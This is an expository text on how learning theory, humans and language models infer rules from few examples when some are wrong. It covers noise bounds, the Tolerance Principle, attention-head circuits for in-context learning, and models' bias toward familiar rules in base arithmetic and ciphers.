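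A learner might suspect that some of the outputs come from ordinary addition and adjust its noise model. This is sensible, but it makes each example less informative. An answer from ordinary addition now has a 10% chance of appearing under base 7, up from 1 in 10,000. Each distinguishing example therefore favours one rule over the other by only 9 to 1, or about 3 bits. If all ten sums distinguish the rules and three are wrong, the lead of four examples is worth about 13 bits instead of 53, which is too little to overcome a head start of 20 bits.

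When yes and no are the only possible labels, and the correct rule and an incorrect rule disagree about an input, a wrong label for that input always matches the incorrect rule.

### When the examples no longer settle the rule

A small set of examples may fail to single out the true rule even when all of them are correct. Errors make this more likely, by an amount that depends on the kind of error. The table compares the true rule with a single rival that agrees with it on half of all inputs, when each example has an independent 10% chance of corruption. It shows how often the true rule fails to fit more examples than the rival does.

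| Number of examples | No errors | Random errors | Errors from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.6% | 23.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 12.3% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

In these cases the examples either favour the rival or leave the choice to the prior. With three to five examples, this happens often enough to distort a test of reasoning. Eight or ten look fairly safe in the table only because the rival is so different from the true rule. If the two rules agree on four-fifths of inputs, eight examples fail to favour the true rule 17% of the time with no errors, 20% with random errors and 26% with errors from the rival. Real tasks also have many rivals instead of one. The text-editing tasks that Si and Zhang gave to recent models are an extreme case, because only one example distinguishes the rules and the error is in that example.

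Adding examples helps only if the rules give different answers for them. A thousand lists of exactly three numbers could not distinguish "remove the last number" from "remove the third number", whether or not any of the examples were wrong.

### What the classical theory guarantees

Angluin and Laird worked out how many examples are enough for the rule with the fewest disagreements to be approximately right. Suppose there are N candidate rules, and the learner wants a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the labels are all correct, it needs (1/ε) × ln(N/δ) examples. If they are noisy, and the noise rate is no more than η, this number is enough:

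2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 rules, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, that means about 100 examples if all are clean, 3,300 at a noise rate of 10% and 53,000 at 40%. These are upper limits on the number needed, and Laird later found a tighter one. They also apply to yes-or-no labels, which carry far less information than a list of numbers. Still, they are so far above the eight or ten examples in a typical prompt that the theory gives no guarantee for a prompt of that size. With so few examples, the learner depends heavily on its prior.

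The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate beforehand. The true rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the noise rate, and every other rule disagrees more often, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is a good estimate of the noise rate, given enough data. But a learner that is free to add exceptions can always reduce this rate to zero, and would conclude that its data were perfect. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may also take an impractical amount of computation. Angluin and Laird prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, even for rules that just list the features an item must have.

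Their guarantee also assumes that every input is equally likely to get a wrong label. In their example of what can happen otherwise, 10% of items are of type a, 90% are of type b, and the true rule is that both types belong to the category. The labels are wrong 60% of the time for a and 48% of the time for b. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average noise rate and just under half. The false rule "only b belongs" disagrees with 47.2%, so it fits the labels better. More data would only make the learner more confident in the false rule, because it can't distinguish an input type whose labels are usually wrong from a real exception.

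Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider the worst case, an adversary who knows the true rule and chooses the bad examples in order to mislead. To learn a rule that is wrong on less than a share ε of cases, they prove, the share of bad examples must be below

ε / (1 + ε)

For an error under 10%, this is about 9%. No learner can do better, however many examples it sees or however long it computes.

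The proof uses two rules whose data look identical after the adversary has corrupted them. Suppose one rule accepts apples and pears, while the other accepts apples and plums. If the first rule is true, the genuine accepted examples are 90% apples and 10% pears, and the adversary adds plums. If the second is true, they are 90% apples and 10% plums, and the adversary adds pears. When the adversary controls one example in eleven, the learner sees nine apples, one pear and one plum in every eleven accepted examples, whichever rule is true. The adversary does the same with the rejected examples. The learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrongly it will misclassify a tenth of the items it should accept.

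Kearns and Li also show that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works when an adversary supplies the bad examples, provided their share is below ε/4 and there are enough examples overall. The method therefore tolerates adversarial noise, but far less of it than random noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the same divide in current theory. Many learning methods can reach any desired accuracy despite random label noise if its rate is below one half, but in the adversarial models the noise rate sets a minimum error.

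An honest mistake can have the same effect as an adversary. The clerk who keeps forgetting to carry at 7 makes errors that all support the same alternative rule, as the adversary's plums do.

### How people treat exceptions

Goodman and colleagues' model of human rule learning allows for mistakes. It multiplies a rule's prior probability by e^(−bQ), where Q is the number of examples the rule gets wrong. The outlier parameter b sets how much each of these examples counts against the rule, and e^(−b) is the assumed probability that any given example is an outlier, which the learner should ignore.

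They illustrate it with nine objects, five of which belong to a category. Each object is described by four yes-or-no features. A rule that uses only the first feature gets seven objects right, while a rule with four conditions gets all nine. When b is 1, the chance of an outlier is 37%, and the one-feature rule has a probability of 23%, tied with another one-feature rule and ahead of all others. When b is 6, the chance of an outlier is 0.25%, and the four-condition rule leads by 5.9% to 2.7%. With b at 1, the model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in how people who had learned this category classified old and new objects.

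People seem to become less forgiving of exceptions to a rule as they see the same examples again. In another experiment that Goodman and colleagues modelled, two features each predicted the category fairly well, and a combination of two others predicted it perfectly. After one round of training, people relied mainly on the two imperfect features, and the model matched them reasonably well with b at 1. By the end they had moved to the perfect combination, and the model fitted best with b at 7. In the model, repeating the same set of examples is equivalent to multiplying b by the number of repetitions. This makes sense if each showing is a new chance to get the example right. But if somebody has copied one misprint ten times, the copies add no evidence, and a learner of this kind would still count them as evidence.

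The labels in that experiment were correct, so it was right to stop dismissing the awkward cases. The results show how people trade simplicity against fit, but not how well they detect real mistakes. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) found that language models matched human behaviour on a rule-learning task at least as well as Bayesian models of this type, which had been the best available. It has the same limitation, because the people in that task received correct feedback after every set of objects.

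Language gives children a different problem, since exceptions such as "went" are correct and have to be remembered. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed an exact limit on how many a rule can bear. According to the Tolerance Principle, which Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, sets out, a child extends a rule to new words only if the number of exceptions is at most

N / ln N

where N is the number of words the rule could apply to. The limit is 4 exceptions for 10 words, 21 for 100 and 144 for 1,000, so the tolerable share falls from 40% to about 14% as the vocabulary grows.

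The formula comes from an argument about speed. Yang assumes that a speaker with a rule first searches a list of exceptions, with the most frequent words at the top, and applies the rule if the word isn't there. Without a rule, the speaker searches a list of all the words. A child adopts whichever system is faster on average. For nine words, searching the full list takes 3.18 steps on average. A rule with four exceptions takes 3.08, so the child adopts it, but a rule with five exceptions takes 3.44, which is slower than using the full list.

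A child who learns this way ends up with a rule and a list of exceptions, rather like the patched list rule, but each exception applies to only one word. Remembering "went" doesn't affect the past tense of any new verb, whereas the clause about lists beginning with 4 gives wrong answers on lists the learner has never seen.

Schuler, Yang and Newport taught 15 children an invented language with nine nouns in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*. The children used "ka" for 91.7% of new nouns when five of the nine formed the plural with "ka" and four were exceptions, but for 16.9% when three were regular and six were exceptions. The corresponding figures for adults were 65.0% and 51.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The children's results fit the Tolerance Principle, but they also fit a simple majority rule, because five of nine nouns is a majority and three is not.

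A study of 14-month-old infants separates the two ideas better. In *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, Shi and Emond (2023) used sets of 16 sentences, for which the limit is 5.77 exceptions. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) report in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* that the infants learned a word-order rule from 11 regular sentences and 5 exceptions but not from 10 and 6, although 10 out of 16 is a majority.

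The principle has critics. It counts each word once, however often the child hears it, but *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology* (Jarosz, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with invented languages that repetition also made people generalise more. Minority patterns also sometimes spread, as when "snuck" began to replace "sneaked". Another objection is that frequency cannot be the only thing that matters. Yang (2023) replies in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* that he never claimed it was, and describes the principle as an account of how frequency interacts with the rest of grammar.

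Friedman and colleagues tested whether a small language model has a similar cut-off. They trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a model designed for child-sized amounts of text, on made-up sentences in which three words appeared and then reappeared in a different order. Some sentences followed the main pattern, and the rest were exceptions that followed another. They then checked whether each copy, given new words, preferred the main pattern to one it had never seen. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, with no significant jump at Yang's limit. The same happened in a second experiment, where the rule was that strings of digits begin with 1 and the exceptions began with 0.

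The model also needed thousands of sentences to learn a word-order rule that infants can learn from fewer than ten, and it learned more when it saw the same sentences ten times instead of four. The model learned by changing its weights, so the result doesn't directly predict what a large model does with examples in a prompt. It does show that a network can balance a rule against its exceptions by degrees, without ever classifying the rule as true or false.

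## How a transformer combines good and bad examples in a single pass

Angluin and Laird's learner counts how many examples each rule gets wrong, which takes several steps. A language model that answers immediately can't write those steps down, so it has to combine all the examples, good and bad, in the single pass that produces the next word or digit. Researchers who traced parts of this calculation in small open models mostly found that the model adds together the examples' contributions, with no separate step to identify and discard bad ones.

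### Attention heads and copying

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words, parts of words or digits) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list. After the final layer, the network turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

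Information moves from one token to another only through attention heads. Even a small language model has hundreds of them. A head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and raises the score of "Lovelace". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made such heads a leading candidate for the main mechanism of in-context learning. But copying can't explain all of it. As *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out, a mechanism that only copies tokens from the prompt must fail when the right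 answer isn't there. The answer is missing from the prompt in most rule induction, because a new input usually needs a new output.

### A circuit for 1 + 1 = 3

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a task that models can't solve by copying. The prompt contains sums that are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and ends with "3 + 3 =". A model that follows the pattern answers 7. All six open models they tested picked up the pattern to some extent, and the most recent were nearly perfect with eight examples.

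To find the heads responsible, they ran Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums. They then transplanted the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second and checked whether the answer moved from 7 back towards 6. The heads that mattered fell into groups, which suggested this sequence:

1. At the equals sign in "1 + 1 =", the early layers draft the ordinary answer, 2.
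2. The next token is 3. Heads at that position attend to the equals sign just before it and record the mismatch.
3. At the last equals sign, the early layers draft 6. Another group, the function induction heads, attends to the answers in the earlier examples, picks up the recorded mismatches and adds a shift of +1.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine the draft with the shift, and 7 gets the highest score.

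The transplants are the evidence for the connections between the groups, and the account of drafts and mismatches is a hypothesis that fits the results. Another test supports the third step. With 16 examples, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those heads' outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

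Each of these heads contributes only part of the +1, and their effects sum to adding one. If the draft is 6, one head raises the score of 7, another lowers the score of 6, and a third raises the scores of all digits above 6.

The same six heads also help the model solve Caesar ciphers and add in base 8. A base-8 sum can match the base-10 sum or differ from it in one or both digits. Ye and colleagues found that when both digits needed changing, the model changed both in only 16% of cases, and when neither did, it still changed one in 7% of cases. It had learned to shift digits but not when to do so. An exception clause also applies only under a condition, so a model of this size may be unable to form one in a single pass. A bad example would then be more likely to make the rule less precise than to add an exception to it.

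### Why removing the heads has a cost

On its own, 1 + 1 = 3 looks like a mistake in ordinary addition. It becomes evidence of a new rule only because the other sums are wrong by the same amount. The heads that record mismatches work on one example at a time, so they would presumably record a typing error in the same way. If one of eight sums were 2 + 2 = 7, the function induction heads would receive seven shifts of +1 and one of +3. Switching off the function induction heads would keep wrong sums from affecting the model's answers, but it would also stop the model from learning off-by-one addition.

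Earlier work had suggested that this kind of protection has almost no downside. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models text to classify after examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. In a toy version, vegetables carry the label "sport", and the model has to label "beet". The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the intermediate numbers at each layer into scores, to read the model's provisional answer there.

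In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. On nearly every dataset the two then separated between layers 13 and 14, which Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer. After it, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and got worse with false ones. The table shows average accuracy (%) over 14 datasets when they disabled different parts of the network after layer 16:

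| GPT-J | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Without the late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Without the late attention heads only | 47.6 | 64.5 |

This effect is called overthinking because the model did better when it stopped early. Part of it was traced to "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and raise those labels' scores. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the gap between false and correct examples, with only a small loss when the examples were correct. When half of the examples were correct, removing the heads closed about 15% of the gap.

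The false examples did little harm to the middle layers' accuracy because GPT-J could do these tasks without learning much from the examples. It could already recognise a positive review, for instance. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, the middle layers did no better than chance when given false examples, since the letters had no prior meaning. The "false" labels in the main experiment also follow a rule, so a learner that relied only on the examples should call a beet a sport.

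Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples all labelled "cat" and then described a dog. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, switching off the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" didn't restore the right answer. It also lowered accuracy when the examples had a balanced mix of labels, because the same heads promote correct labels.

### Each example adds a share

If heads add up information from the examples, a single bad one may simply lose the vote. Suppose that n examples have equal influence and k of them follow a rival rule. The true rule's lead over the rival is then

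(n − 2k) / n

of what it would be with clean examples. With ten examples, one bad one leaves 80% of the lead and three leave 40%. Random errors again do less damage.

Combining examples in a single pass resembles the earlier comparison between a true rule and its rival, except that a bad example keeps its share of influence even if all the others contradict it. The clean examples can outweigh it, but the transformer never treats it as a mistake. It can therefore still change the result if the clean examples outweigh it only slightly, or if the transformer gives it more weight than the rest.

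The most detailed evidence comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which traces how three models with three to four billion parameters label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for a pleasant sentence and "bar" for an unpleasant one. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers mark each label with the class of the sentence before it. When the model labels a new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers attend to the labels marked with that sentence's class and copy them. In the main model, Qwen3-4B, no head contributes more than a small part of the answer, so the result is a sum over many heads as well as over examples.

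In these heads, the matching examples share a roughly fixed amount of attention. One head gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so each label's share fell from 3% to about 2%. Adding a good example therefore reduces the influence of a bad one, as expected from averaging.

One bad example still did substantial harm in a short prompt. Gao and Gao took six-example prompts and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, keeping the original label, which was now wrong. This typically cut Qwen's odds in favour of the right answer by a factor of about six when the labels were rare words, and by a factor of about 2.6 when they were labels such as "foo". Swapping in a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%, so the damage came from the wrong label rather than the new wording.

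The examples also don't influence the answer equally. The copying heads give more weight to the most recent examples, and about two dozen other heads partly counteract this by lowering the score of the latest label. Even so, reordering the examples changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts. This may help explain why, in the experiments of Jiao and colleagues, the harm from a corrupted example depended on its position in the list. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) found that most heads aren't selective about an example's class and copy label information almost at random, which biases the answer towards the most common label in the prompt.

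Jiao and colleagues also looked inside their models as they inferred the meaning of an unknown operator. Simple classifiers trained on the models' intermediate values could detect both the true operator and the one in the corrupted example from the early and middle layers onwards, but a clear preference appeared only in the late layers. By the last layer, the true operator had a probability of 53% with clean examples. With one corrupted example, this fell to 39%, while the wrong operator rose from 0% to 22%. The wrong operator therefore received over a third of the probability assigned to the two, although the corrupted example was at most a quarter of the evidence, as the shortest prompts had four examples.

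Disabling the five to ten heads most sensitive to corruption gave a relative improvement of at most 11%, in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The gain never reached 2% in the four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Disabling random heads made performance worse. If the influence of a bad example is spread over many heads, as the work of Gao and Gao suggests, disabling a few can't remove much of it.

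### Networks trained for a single family of rules

Averaging can work much better than this. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained small transformers from scratch on nothing but formulas of the form

z = ax + by (mod 29)

where "mod 29" means taking the remainder after division by 29. The network sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z, but not a and b, and has to give z for a new x and y. The tests used pairs of a and b that had not come up in training.

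He and colleagues identified two methods in the networks' answers. Suppose a is 2 and b is 3. The first method scales a single example. If x = 1 and y = 2 gave 8, then x = 3 and y = 6 must give three times as much, 24. The second method combines examples. If x = 1 and y = 0 gave 2, then adding twice that example to the earlier one shows that x = 3 and y = 2 must give 12. A two-layer network relied on scaling, while a four-layer network started with scaling and moved on to combining when it had enough examples.

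He and colleagues then corrupted some of the example outputs. In long prompts, a single bad example made no difference to the four-layer network, whatever its position, and the network still performed well with about 40% of the examples corrupted. The two-layer network lacked this resistance and soon failed as the number of corrupted examples grew. The researchers take this as a hint that the deeper network uses a weighted average of the examples.

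Combining examples could still give the right answer when 40% of them are corrupted. About 36% of all pairs contain two good examples (0.6 × 0.6), and almost any such pair is enough to work out the answer. Those pairs all agree. The other pairs give wrong answers, but if the errors are random, these are scattered over 28 possible values, so none of them gets much support. A network that relies on a single multiple gets the wrong answer whenever that example is corrupted. The experiment doesn't show that the four-layer network compares pairs. It also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, since the shallower network used a different method and was already less accurate with clean examples.

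Training on one kind of formula gives these networks another advantage. They have never learned exception clauses or other kinds of rule, so they can't respond to an error by adding an exception or switching to a more familiar rule. Angluin and Laird's method needs conditions close to these.

Bad examples also distort averaging more when the outputs are quantities, because one wildly wrong number shifts the average, while one wrong label among ten still leaves the right label ahead. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a 12-layer transformer to infer linear formulas with 20 unknown coefficients. It coped with moderate random errors spread over all the examples, up to a standard deviation of about 0.45 for bell-shaped noise. When only some of the examples had errors, but large ones, the limit was about 0.22, and the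 transformer did worse than simple statistical methods.

### Wrong labels and what the model already knows

Much of the evidence that language models can tolerate bad examples comes from text classification. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave models ten examples similar to the new text, drawn from a collection in which they had changed up to half of the labels. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023:

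| Task | No errors | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 72.3 | 72.1 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| Sentiment, on a five-point scale | 47.7 | 46.4 | 42.7 | 39.2 |
| Is a tweet hate speech? | 74.6 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 57.5 |

At 10% noise, accuracy fell by about three points at most. A drop this small fits the averaging account, but it would also happen if the model largely ignored the labels. With two possible answers and half the labels wrong, the labels contain no information, so any accuracy above chance must come from somewhere else, such as prior knowledge.

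Gao and Gao measured how much prior knowledge contributes. They used ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, and compared the model's preferences before and after exchanging the two words throughout the prompt. The exchange reverses the examples' contribution but not that of the words' meanings, so the comparison separates the two. With the original labels, Qwen3-4B favoured the correct one by an average of 5.4 nats, a logarithmic unit, which corresponds to odds of about 220 to 1. The examples contributed about 2.9 nats and the words' meanings about 2.5. With the labels exchanged, the two contributions nearly cancelled out.

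Suppose the labels are random, so the examples contribute nothing on balance. The odds would still be about 12 to 1 in favour of the right answer because of what the label words mean. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the odds would be even. Robustness to wrong labels is therefore weak evidence of robust rule induction unless the model can't do the task without the examples. The operator puzzles of Jiao and colleagues meet that condition, since their models were at chance without examples, and a single error in the examples considerably reduced performance.

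In the dog-and-cat experiment, Liu also varied the mix of labels. Qwen3-8B labelled 86% of the dogs correctly when half of the eight examples were labelled "dog", 42% when only one was, and none when all eight were labelled "cat". A smaller Llama model had the right answer in its middle layers almost every time, even when every example was labelled "cat", but lost it by layer 14 of 16. Even with balanced examples, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 49% over the last few layers. The information that a barking animal is a dog was present in both cases, but the final answer depended heavily on the labels in the prompt.

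Errors in the examples do more harm when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing from a few labels. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on question answering, reading comprehension and writing code, with 20% to 60% of the example answers wrong. Accuracy fell clearly as the share of wrong answers rose. Using eight examples instead of two didn't help and often made the results worse, although a vote among the examples should become more reliable as more are added.

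A likely reason is that these examples share no common rule. Ten sums in base 7 all bear on the same rule, whereas the answers to ten trivia questions are unrelated. In one example, the prompt includes a question about the smallest unit of an organ, with the answer "Earth" instead of "Cells". When then asked for the smallest units of living things, the model also answers "Earth". It has copied the answer to the most similar question, and a correct answer to some other question would not counteract that.

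### Larger models

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but some evidence suggests that the mechanisms persist as models grow. Gao and Gao found the same parts in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and Halawi and colleagues found no clear link between overthinking and size in models of up to 20 billion. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) traced attention heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using prompts of 24 examples. It corrupted labels to find which heads matter, but did not measure how many errors the model could withstand.

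None of these studies traces how a leading model of 2026 handles one wrong example in ten. The developers of most such models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't transplant or disable individual heads. A larger model might average over its examples more evenly, or it might have learned to give less weight to an example that contradicts the rest. Either would let it follow the true rule, so researchers couldn't tell which it does from its answers alone.

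## How familiar patterns displace the correct rule

A language model learns from its training text that sums carry at 10 and that a scrambled word is probably a Caesar cipher. These expectations influence how it interprets any set of examples, much as the ordinary meanings of "animal" and "food" influence a small model in a labelling task. If there are few examples, or some of them are wrong, the model can apply a familiar rule instead of the correct one.

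Suppose a learner considers ordinary addition about a million times (20 bits) more likely than addition in base 7, then sees three sums whose answers differ between the two rules. Under the earlier noise model, where 10% of outputs are wrong and each error can take 1,000 forms, each sum that is correct in base 7 favours base 7 by about 13 bits.

| The three sums | Evidence for base 7 | Rule the learner chooses |
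|---|---|---|
| All correct | 39 bits | Base 7 |
| One has a random error | 26 bits | Base 7 |
| One is an everyday sum | 13 bits | Ordinary addition |

The everyday sum changes the learner's choice because it cancels out a correct one. With ten sums, one of them an everyday sum, base 7 would lead by about 85 bits even after subtracting the learner's initial preference, so the learner would still choose base 7. Such a learner is therefore vulnerable to a single familiar-looking error only when it has very few examples. Language models are vulnerable in other cases too.

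### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, measured how much models depend on familiar rules. They changed the rules of eleven kinds of task that models could often do, while keeping the general method for solving them the same. These counterfactual tasks include chess with the knights and bishops swapped, a version of Python that counts list positions from 1, and addition in bases other than 10. The prompt states the new rule, so the model only has to apply it.

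GPT-4 and three other models of the time generally did much worse under the changed rules. GPT-4 could tell whether a chess opening was legal 88% of the time with the usual starting position, but only 54% of the time with the pieces swapped, when guessing would give 50%. It had understood the change, since it answered every question about where the swapped pieces stood. Wu and colleagues ran a comprehension check of this kind for each task. For addition, they asked for the next number after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy (%) when it reasoned step by step:

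| Addition task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Four digits, no examples | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Two digits, 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 got at least 90% of the next-number questions right in every base. On two-digit sums, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are the closest to 10. How common a rule is therefore seems to matter more here than how closely it resembles ordinary addition.

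Some of the gap may reflect difficulty, because base 11 has an extra digit to learn and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. The worked examples also closed most of the gap, raising accuracy in base 9 by 50 points. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained, but with examples GPT-4 could do much of what it had failed to do without them.

### What later models changed

Ciphers separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty more clearly. Moving each letter 12 places takes the same steps as moving it 13, but the 13-place cipher is far more common because internet forums use it to hide spoilers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had appreciable success only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, even though the prompt included the size of the shift.

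In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. For instance, it formed acronyms correctly from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, and from the first letters every time. But the gap between common and rare versions returned when the team made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more reasoning for the less familiar second-letter acronyms than for the first-letter ones, even though it was almost equally accurate on both.

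Some recent open models still struggle with unfamiliar number bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told eight reasoning models the rules of base 7 and gave them 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition, with numbers of up to ten digits, at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. The unfamiliar base may not explain this whole gap, because multiplication is harder than addition in any base and a limit on response length may have cut some attempts short. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt but 98% at least once in 32, so it could apply the unfamiliar rule, but not reliably.

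Models can give a familiar answer even when an explicit instruction calls for a different one. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems that changed a basic convention, such as the order of operations. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 new ones, and leading models that were nearly perfect on the originals often gave the standard solution to the altered versions. *BrainBench* (2026) reports average accuracy of 40% on everyday questions with an unstated physical constraint. A typical mistake is to recommend walking to a nearby car wash, which leaves the car behind. None of these tests requires a model to infer a rule from examples, but they suggest that a model that has found an unfamiliar rule may still follow a familiar one instead.

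### Three failures with no corrupted examples

Li and colleagues publish three responses in which a model infers a wrong rule, even though every example that appears in those responses is correct.

In the first, the true rule is addition in base 9. The model works out the ordinary sum for all ten examples, calls it "the correct sum", and states that the output is consistently 10 more. The differences are easy to check:

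| Example | Ordinary sum | Output shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 + 68 | 136 | 147 | 11 |
| 80 + 42 | 122 | 132 | **10** |
| 76 + 17 | 93 | 104 | 11 |
| 38 + 14 | 52 | 53 | 1 |
| 43 + 84 | 127 | 137 | **10** |
| 48 + 55 | 103 | 114 | 11 |
| 72 + 56 | 128 | 138 | **10** |
| 34 + 46 | 80 | 81 | 1 |
| 88 + 15 | 103 | 114 | 11 |
| 67 + 40 | 107 | 117 | **10** |

"Add the numbers, then add 10" fits only four of the ten examples. Carrying at 9 instead of 10 makes the written answer 1 higher than the ordinary sum if the right-hand column carries, and 10 higher if the left-hand column does. The model's rule is right only when the left column carries and the right one doesn't. This happens in about 41% of random two-digit sums with a carry, so the rule has almost no chance of passing a ten-example test.

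In the second response, the correct rule is addition in base 7, but the model guesses base 8 and tests the guess on three sums. For 34 + 62 it gets 116, but the output is 126. For 56 + 30 it gets 106 instead of 116, and for 22 + 25 it gets 47 instead of 50. These results clearly count against base 8, yet the model concludes that the outputs are sums in base 8.

In the third, the cipher is Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. The model tests for a Caesar cipher by measuring how far each letter has moved. It finds several different distances, which should rule out a Caesar cipher. Instead, it writes that some examples might be incorrect, or that several rules might be in use, and chooses a shift of 21 places because that distance "appears frequently". The mapping it writes out, in which a becomes v and b becomes w, is right only for c and p. No shift can match Atbash on more than two letters.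 C and p make up 11 of the 75 letters in the examples, and the shift doesn't encipher any of the ten words correctly.

Li and colleagues also read the failed Atbash responses of DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model they tested, and found that it too treated Atbash as a shift cipher. This failure can therefore occur without corruption, though corruption could make it more likely.

### The cost of warning about mistakes

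The model had some reason to suspect errors in the Atbash examples, because the prompt warned that some might be wrong. When such a warning is true, it can keep a learner from adding an exception to its rule to explain a typing mistake. But it also makes it easy for a model to dismiss any evidence against its first guess as an error.

A sensible use of the warning would account for how many errors the guess requires. If one word in ten didn't fit a Caesar cipher, a mistake would be a plausible explanation, but here all ten would have to be wrong. The mistakes would also have to be consistent, since a becomes z all eight times it appears.

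All the prompts that Li and colleagues publish contain the warning, so their results can't show how often it causes a model to dismiss good examples. The model might have forced the cipher into a shift even without the warning. To measure how much the warning reduces performance, an experimenter would need to give a model the same clean examples with and without it and compare how many tasks the model solves.

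Models sometimes dismiss correct information even when the prompt doesn't invite them to. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. One prompt said that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model dismissed this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Jang and colleagues call this "input distrust". On altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right in only 49% of the responses that showed it had understood the new condition, so the errors don't come only from failing to notice the change.

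### Gaps between comparable tasks

If familiar rules have an advantage, a model should do better on common rules than on rare ones of similar difficulty. Li and colleagues' results mostly fit this prediction. The table gives task accuracy (%) with clean examples and written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 7 | 3.0 | 83.5 |
| Addition in base 8 | 22.0 | 96.0 |
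| Addition in base 9 | 3.0 | 81.5 |
| Caesar cipher | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Atbash cipher | 27.0 | 31.5 |

Both models do best in base 8, although the rule differs from that for base 7 or base 9 by only one number. An interpreter runs the finished function, so mistakes in applying the rule can't explain the difference, but mistakes in checking a guess still could.

Simplicity doesn't explain the cipher gap either. For lower-case letters, Atbash takes only `chr(219 - ord(c))` in Python, while a Caesar cipher needs extra code to wrap round from z to a, so a learner that preferred short Python programs would favour Atbash. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) similarly distinguishes how complex a cipher is from how common it is, though only among shift ciphers.

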